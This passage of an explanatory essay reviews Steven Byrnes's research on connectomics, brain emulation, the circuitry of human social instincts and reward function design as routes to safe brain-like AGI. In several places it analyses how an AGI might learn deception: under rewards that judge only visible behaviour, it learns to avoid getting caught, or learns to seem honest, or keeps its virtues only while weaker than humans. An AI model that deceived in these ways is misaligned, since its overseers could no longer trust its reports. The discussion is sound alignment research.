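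Studies of fruit flies can test whether wiring is more informative about innate circuits. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), a study of models based on fly connectomes, compares a model of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, with control versions under 200 assumptions about physiology that the connectome doesn't show. The real arrangement of the dopamine neurons, which carry the training signals, did better than the control in 51% of all cases, and in 88% of the 95 cases in which the model learned well. It never did clearly worse. The wiring that carries smell signals to the learning cells made no clear difference in 99% of cases, which fits the idea that it is largely random. Byrnes would expect this contrast between innate teaching signals and the inputs used for learning.

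The same study also shows how a map can mislead. For the connections leaving the learning cells, the result depended on how much one subtype of cell contributed to representing smells. If modellers adjusted their settings until the model learned well, the real wiring looked better than the control. But with the settings suggested by imaging data, the model with the real wiring learned badly. Either the model lacks something important or the imaging estimate is wrong, and modellers can't tell which from the wiring.

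This problem could be worse in the hypothalamus. Many cells there release neuropeptides such as oxytocin, which can drift to neurons that the releasing cell has no synapse with. Two cells that look unconnected on the map may therefore affect each other, and an ordinary connectome won't show which cells have the right receptors. Byrnes accepts that wiring data alone is not enough. He wants researchers to combine it with data on peptides and receptors, and expects that they will still need plenty of interpretation and follow-up experiments.

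The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard that interpretation can be. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s, but Jain and Lichtman write that a grand synthesis of its genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been elusive. When a reader brought up the worm, Byrnes answered that the hard part was going from the map to a simulation, and that in some ways a human brain might be easier to simulate. A possible reason, on his theory, is that most of the human brain repeats a few kinds of learning circuit, whereas nearly every neuron in the worm has its own job.

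But that makes the worm a bigger problem for his main argument, because in this respect it resembles the hypothalamus. Biologists have had a complete map of a small, largely innate nervous system for 40 years and still can't work out its behaviour from the wiring. Byrnes needs only a rough program for compassion, not a full simulation, and he can use behaviour and evolution to narrow down the possibilities. Even so, most of the work would probably remain after the hypothalamus was mapped.

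Mapping these regions also takes more than a small cube of tissue. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* describes tracing individual neurons from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, and finding the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse. A cubic millimetre of brainstem would contain only the start of such a cell and would miss most of its targets.

### Running a brain as software

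Byrnes's second reason concerns whole brain emulation, which is running a particular person's brain as software in enough detail to reproduce that person's behaviour. People would roughly know what they were getting. An emulation of a kind, reasonably clever person should be kind and reasonably clever, whereas another kind of AGI might have alien motives and unknown abilities. People could run many sped-up emulations and have them work on AI safety for centuries of subjective time. Governments could allow emulations and ban every other kind of AGI. Developers might make more capable minds by enlarging an emulation's cortex and keeping its innate drives, though Byrnes isn't sure this would be possible or wise. A reviewer of the post added that an AI could study an emulation to learn what humans value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to be useful otherwise.

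Byrnes has usually considered all this desirable but unrealistic. Nobody can measure and simulate every molecule in a brain, so researchers have to know which details matter. He thinks that to learn this, they need to know what each part of the brain is for and what algorithm it uses. By then they will know enough to build brain-like AGI, and someone will probably do so before an emulation is ready.

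If a complete human connectome already existed when researchers worked out the brain's algorithms, brain emulations and brain-like AGI might arrive almost together. Byrnes thought that, with great secrecy and luck, emulations could then arrive a year or two before AGI. He also listed ways this could fail. The version of the algorithms that runs best on chips might be unable to hold a person's existing memories without losing some. AGI developers could replace a brain part they didn't understand with an artificial one, but this wouldn't be acceptable in a copy of a person. Memories might depend on data that connectomes lack, and an adult mind might adapt badly to a new body.

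This plan depends on whether researchers understand the cortex or the innate drives first. If they understand the cortex but not the drives, their emulations will have the wrong drives, and so lack what was supposed to make them safe. Byrnes suggests that people might still run such an emulation for a minute, before it became deranged, and ask it what felt wrong. If researchers understand the drives first, he prefers emulations to brain-like AGI, mainly because brain-like AGI, unlike an emulation, would need to learn everything from scratch, which he considers a major problem for safety.

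A later essay on an online forum argues that research on emulation does more harm than good. Its author agrees that a finished emulation would be very valuable. But researchers would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn, and AI companies could use these long before anyone had emulated a whole person. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would make things worse. Using machine learning to fill the gaps wouldn't help much, because it is easier to find a replacement part that works than one that works the way the human part does. Leaving out long-term learning would be safer, but the result would stop resembling a person after a minute or so, and the author doubts it would be more useful than a language model.

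This objection is strong against funding emulation as a goal, but much weaker against making maps. The author is open to connectomics that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the learning algorithms, and believes Byrnes's case for it "a little bit". Byrnes also separates the two when he discusses Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to map a human brain and simulate it. He doubts the simulation will work, but supports the company because he wants the map.

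### How soon and how expensive

In 2023 Byrnes had a vague impression that it was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer at the Princeton lab that led the first map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain replied that this was too optimistic. The engineer thought a mouse connectome might take about a decade and a primate one a few decades, with proofreading as the main bottleneck. He was fairly sure that AGI would arrive well before brain emulation. Byrnes answered that he had described a hope, not a forecast, and that newer methods might scale much better.

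So far the engineer looks closer to the truth. Maps of the fly have become much more complete, and Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* covers every neuron in a male's brain and nerve cord. Google did this work with Janelia and other partners, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. But Jain and Lichtman wrote in 2026 that many labs were still trying to work out how to map a whole mouse brain, and that the human samples mapped so far were about a millionth of a brain. With three years left in the decade, a primate connectome by 2030 looks very unlikely.

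Five microscopes working at the pace of the MICrONS programme would need roughly 250 years to photograph a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

E11 Bio, a non-profit in California, is trying a cheaper method. E11 Bio (2024) describes making each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which works as a barcode. Software can then recognise a cell by its barcode wherever its fibres turn up, so people should have fewer tracing errors to correct. By E11's figures, this proofreading makes up 95% of current costs, so eliminating it would make a map 20 times cheaper. E11 also swells the tissue until light microscopes can see the fine details, which it says gives similar resolution to electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. It has told Byrnes that its technology should be able to measure neuropeptide receptors together with the wiring, which would fill one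 of the most important gaps in a map of the hypothalamus. But living cells have to make the barcodes, so the method suits mice much better than people.

AI could help with connectomics more than with most other research on the Steering Subsystem, because tracing and proofreading are done on computers. If AI removes the bottleneck in tracing and proofreading, connectomics may be one of the few parts of research on the Steering Subsystem that can progress as fast as AI research on learning.

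### A proposal to map social brains

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Marblestone and Payne, who are both close to connectomics technology, ask the US Congress to fund it. They point out that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and propose a new organisation that would spend $150 million over five years, including about $50 million on equipment, and publish five complete brain maps. They say a connectome that experts once expected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost closer to $30 million, and later ones even less because they can be made with the same machines.

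The animals were chosen for their different social lives and include a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. The map of the first mouse brain would be ready by the end of the second year. In the fourth year, the organisation would invite AI safety researchers to search the maps for steering circuits.

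Comparing species is a sensible way to find social circuits, since a difference between a vole's hypothalamus and a mouse's might help explain why voles bond. But with only one vole, researchers couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from the species or the individual. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, let alone rodents.

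Marblestone and Payne's cost estimate is informed but not independent. Both have a direct interest in the technology, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. They also list Byrnes's series as further reading, and Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's post about connectomics.

The proposal would also publish wiring maps of whole brains, including the cortex, in a form that any AI lab could search. Marblestone and Payne advertise uses in energy-efficient chips and brain-inspired AI as well as in safety. The extra data would do little harm if Byrnes is right that wiring reveals little about learning, but if he is wrong, the project would bring both discoveries forward. It would fit his argument better to publish the hypothalamus and brainstem maps first and hold back the cortex until researchers had studied them.

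## Work on social instincts from 2022 to 2026

Byrnes gives five stars out of five to a research programme he calls reverse-engineering human social instincts. Researchers would find the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem behind compassion, spite or the wish for approval, and work out each circuit's inputs and outputs. They would then explain how these fairly simple reactions lead, over years of learning, to moral thought and behaviour. He wants the answer as readable pseudocode that fits everyday experience, evolution and brain anatomy.

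Byrnes sees two routes to a safe brain-like AGI, which he calls "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". His research on social instincts serves the second. In the first, developers decide what they want the system to do, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and shape its motives directly. In the second, they give it an edited version of the drives that sometimes make people kind, presumably without the lust for power. They would not choose its goals, but they would trust it because they understood where those goals came from.

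Byrnes pursues both social instincts and controlled AGI because nobody knows whether either would work or which would be better. The two can also be combined, for example by giving a controlled AGI some social instincts in case its other motives fail. He has been more optimistic about social instincts, since there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature. A controlled AGI would also keep learning after its developers had taught it to value being helpful, and its concept of helpfulness might break down in new situations. For example, he asks whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. By December 2025 he thought both approaches had severe problems that might have no solution.

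### Xiu, Jun and Fang

Suppose a man feels a rush of pleasure when Jun tells him that Xiu thinks he is cute. On Byrnes's theory, an innate circuit produces the pleasure, but the genome can't specify which learned pattern means Xiu, just as it can't for debt or popularity. Specifying roughly where the pattern sits in the cortex wouldn't help, because the news that Fang thinks he is cute would involve the same regions and might give him no pleasure. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how an innate circuit can react to the meaning of a thought when it has no built-in way to interpret that thought.

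In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes aimed only to suggest the kinds of algorithm that might solve the symbol grounding problem for social instincts. He suspected that people briefly simulate what others feel, and that innate circuits react to the simulation. He recalled in his review of 2024 that for years he didn't have a single example of an instinct that might work this way. He found one in late 2023, when he guessed that people have an innate drive to be liked and admired. He then spent most of 2024 working out how a brain could implement it.

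Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special machinery in the brain. He thinks it follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, so it didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. A brain that has learned to dislike its own pain would also dislike seeing someone else's, because the two are similar. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If seeing a friend stub a toe never hurts the person watching, her brain should learn the difference and she should stop wincing.

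*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* also presents a more hopeful view than Byrnes's. It suggests that simulating other people already produces a weak drive to satisfy their preferences, in which case progress in capability and alignment may be closely linked. If either view is right, developers could get much of what they need without decoding the hypothalamus. But the sociopaths in Byrnes's earlier argument understand other people well enough to manipulate them, so simulating others well can't be enough to make someone care about them.

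### A smile from the boss

Byrnes gave his own answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). To see how it would work, suppose an employee hands a report to her boss, Zoe, who reads it, looks up and smiles.

1. Circuits in the employee's brainstem detect a face turning towards her. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species.
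2. Her attention moves to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings normally has to match those sensations. Without that constraint, it settles on the feeling that best fits Zoe, which is pleasure.
3. A learned predictor, one of the Thought Assessors, picks up this activity and sends a signal for pleasure to the hypothalamus. It has learned only at moments when she was attending to her own body, so it responds to Zoe's pleasure as it would to hers.
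4. The hypothalamus receives the pleasure signal while the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is on. Together they mean that somebody else seems pleased.
5. If the employee sees Zoe as a friend, the hypothalamus issues a reward. If she sees Zoe as an enemy, it issues a punishment.

Byrnes uses Step 3 to avoid his own objection to Millidge. If the predictor kept learning while the employee looked at Zoe, it would learn that Zoe often feels pleasure when the employee doesn't, and it would stop responding. He therefore supposes that the brain switches off this learning whenever the employee's attention leaves her own body.

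The reward also depends on arousal, the jolt of alertness that comes with an important encounter. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a rough formula captures most of it:

R = C × F × A × P

Here R is the reward. C is 1 when the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is on and 0 when it is off. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, A is arousal, and P is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. A boss and a neighbour may both be friends, but if the boss causes three times the arousal, her smile produces three times the reward. The formula leaves out Byrnes's expectation that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

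He was surprised to find that the same circuit could explain the wish for approval. Eye contact, a turned face and a greeting all trigger the detectors strongly, and at such moments the other person is usually thinking about the employee. She therefore often gets a reward when Zoe is pleased with her in particular, and she comes to want Zoe's good opinion as well as Zoe's happiness. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

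| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants them to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants them to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward can lead people to avoid a suffering friend as well as to help, because thinking about the friend's suffering is unpleasant. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, is unimportant or deserves it, or they can stop seeing the sufferer as a person. Byrnes finds this avoidance less puzzling than why anyone ever pays attention to a friend in pain. Part of his explanation is Approval Reward, since people enjoy the thought that others would admire their compassion.

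Approval Reward also works when nobody is watching, because people can imagine how they would look to those they admire. In a passage of *Social drives 2* reprinted in *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he thinks pride comes from it. Pride leads people to follow norms in private. It also restrains sympathy, which on its own would lead people to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks.

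### How much of this is known

Byrnes calls his general picture of the brain "rock-solid", along with the first parts of the mechanism, the innate detectors and learned predictors. He is fairly happy with his account of attention and simulated feelings. He calls the compassion and spite circuit itself speculative and, at best, oversimplified. Nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friend from enemy. In the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025), he guesses that they are among the unstudied hypothalamic cell groups.

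Experiments show that rats have some kind of social instinct. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. These are flexible choices rather than fixed reflexes, but Byrnes admits that a mechanism much simpler than his proposed circuit could produce them, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. He has found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, as the other half of his circuit would suggest.

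An experiment described by USC Dornsife provides some evidence from people too. Participants came to care more about someone after that person's joy had become linked to a reward for the participants, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's earlier suggestion that people who bring us good things move towards "friend". It fits Millidge's theory about as well, because he also expects concern for others to grow out of ordinary reward learning.

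To test the theory directly, researchers would trace where neurons in the brainstem's face detector send their fibres, then study each target in turn, looking for the "thinking of a conspecific" signal. Better wiring maps would speed this up. Until someone does it, Byrnes mainly checks the theory against everyday life, including his own family's. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes once thought that people want approval from those they admire, but he now thinks they want it from anyone who feels important to them, and he has changed the theory to match.

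Readers have found cases that fit the theory less well. One commenter on *Social drives 1* cited 1988 research in which being outperformed at something important hurt more when the winner was a close friend. The commenter also noted that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes could answer that a person can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, as he has said about "frenemies". But if people can switch at any moment and nobody can measure it, the theory can explain almost any reaction after the fact.

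Another reader asked how Approval Reward could lead people to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishing liars as a sign of valuing honesty, so some other motive must have started the custom. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at those who make their lives worse, and that others then learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes hadn't worked out how that initial anger turns a friend into an enemy.

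In May 2026, Byrnes published a third version of the 2024 work as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The theory shows that an innate circuit could in principle respond to learned thoughts about other people, but whether the human brain contains this circuit is still an open question.

### Designing reward functions

Byrnes sees the same neglect in AI as in neuroscience. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can have huge effects. If programmers swap the rewards for winning and losing in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, it will become extremely good at losing.

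A programmer who tries to punish an AI for lying ends up punishing it for getting caught. A reward function that depends only on visible behaviour gives successful deception the same reward as honesty, so Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn to deceive. He calls such rewards "behaviorist" and thinks almost all existing ones are of this type. Human social drives also respond to thoughts. Byrnes says, for example, that he would refuse to vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his wife, even if no one would ever find out.

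In January 2026 Byrnes added reward function design to the open problems in his series. He gave it four stars, or five for work aimed narrowly at alignment. He hopes it will provide the theory needed to explain how human social instincts work, and give developers of brain-like AGI a usable literature when they need to write a reward function. One reader of the 2025 post thought reward function design would matter for language models too, since developers increasingly train them with rewards that another model assigns based on written principles.

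Better rewards can also make AI more capable. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward given only for finishing a task is often hard to learn from, so experts search by trial and error for rewards that improve performance and speed up learning. Replying to a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes counted such reward shaping as part of the field, along with curiosity, which belongs to his Category A.

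The field Byrnes wants to build covers some of the knowledge he wants to delay. A circuit for compassion would probably do little to help an AI design a computer chip, but the more general principles are riskier. For example, he thinks people get rewards merely from realising something, such as that a confusing remark was a compliment. An AI that worked this way might need less experience to learn, because it wouldn't have to wait for rewards from events in the world. On his theory, studying steering is still safer than studying the cortex, but each idea about rewards needs the same check for dangerous uses that he applies to neuroscience.

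### Putting human drives into a machine

Even a complete account of human social instincts wouldn't tell developers how an AGI with those instincts would behave. Such an AGI wouldn't grow up in a human body and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person, so developers couldn't predict its behaviour just from that of people. Byrnes thinks they will need to know how instincts and experience combine to produce morality. He says that explaining this would take a textbook, and that nobody has written one.

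Researchers probably won't decode all the circuitry either. Byrnes hopes that a fifth of it might account for four-fifths of human social behaviour, but he has no evidence for those proportions. The undecoded part could also include whatever restrains the rest.

He also hopes to remove the bad drives and keep the good ones. In his circuit, developers could fix F at a positive value, so that the AGI never saw anyone as an enemy. But the predictor in step 3 learns about other people's feelings from the AGI's own, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes suggests that it may need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Sympathy and the desire for approval are harder to separate, since the same circuit produces both, and the desire for approval can turn into a strong desire for status.

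Byrnes expects commercial and military competition to create pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish, ruthless ones. This could undo even a good design, and his research on instincts does not solve the problem.

Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving human family, as people often suggest, would help only if the AGI had the instincts to respond to it. He notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that someone was often seriously injured. Jilk and colleagues (2017) proposed installing human social instincts first and then raising the AGI in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, though he doubts that it is necessary. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left home, and what it found rewarding elsewhere could outweigh much of what its family had taught it.

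In December 2025 he wrote that his biggest concern about this route was probably that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and can't overpower everyone else. These conditions might have to hold for as long as the agent runs, and he doubted that developers could provide them. *Alignment is social* (2025) gives some independent support for this worry. It describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If societies solve that problem partly through outside pressure, copying people's internal drives will copy only part of the solution.

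### A truth-seeking nerd

Byrnes took up this worry in a long 2026 post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, after spending four months on how an AGI could use human-like drives. He lists three ways such drives could fail. The AGI might care about the wrong beings, its honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power, or its wish for a particular future might eventually override its virtues.

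Byrnes argues both sides of the question of whether virtues can survive extreme differences in power. He is scrupulously honest, and when he is tempted to lie he pictures getting caught. A superintelligence could be certain that it wouldn't be caught. On the other hand, he minds being dishonest even when the other person wouldn't care, and people often try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them. He concludes that some virtues can survive, but only if the motives behind them develop in the right way.

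Byrnes describes two ways a person might come to take pride in something. A child might become proud of knowing every Disney princess because the popular older children admire such knowledge, or because she loves the films. He calls these paths "person-first" and "desire-first". An AGI that learned honesty person-first, by seeking people's approval, might only learn to seem honest, which is easier. He therefore prefers the desire-first path. He would give the AGI a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this grew into pride in finding the truth and telling people about it. Such a dislike would help almost any AI learn, so publishing the details could speed up AGI as well as make it safer.

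The resulting AGI would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" with a temperament rather like Byrnes's own. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and tell people its conclusions. Byrnes expects the plan to fail but likes every alternative even less. It could fail because the AGI tells people what they want to hear, or because the AGI is right and people ignore it.

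Developers would also have to identify the AGI's concepts of human emotions before they could attach rewards to them. Byrnes thinks this would be easier with a full model of human emotions, which nobody has. He next wants to compare his theory with personality research, to see whether differences between people reflect innate drives of different strengths.

A reader questioned the plan's use of disagreeable nerds as its human model. The reader suggested that they may choose what to investigate and argue about because of an unconscious calculation of status, in which case an AGI without that motive wouldn't behave like them. Byrnes replied that status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, and that people sometimes defend a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it. His reply depends on the same theory of learning from scratch that he is using to design the AGI.

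*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. Developers of a system that learns mainly from rewards would still have to find a reward that produces such motives, but they would no longer have to wait for neuroscientists to explain compassion.
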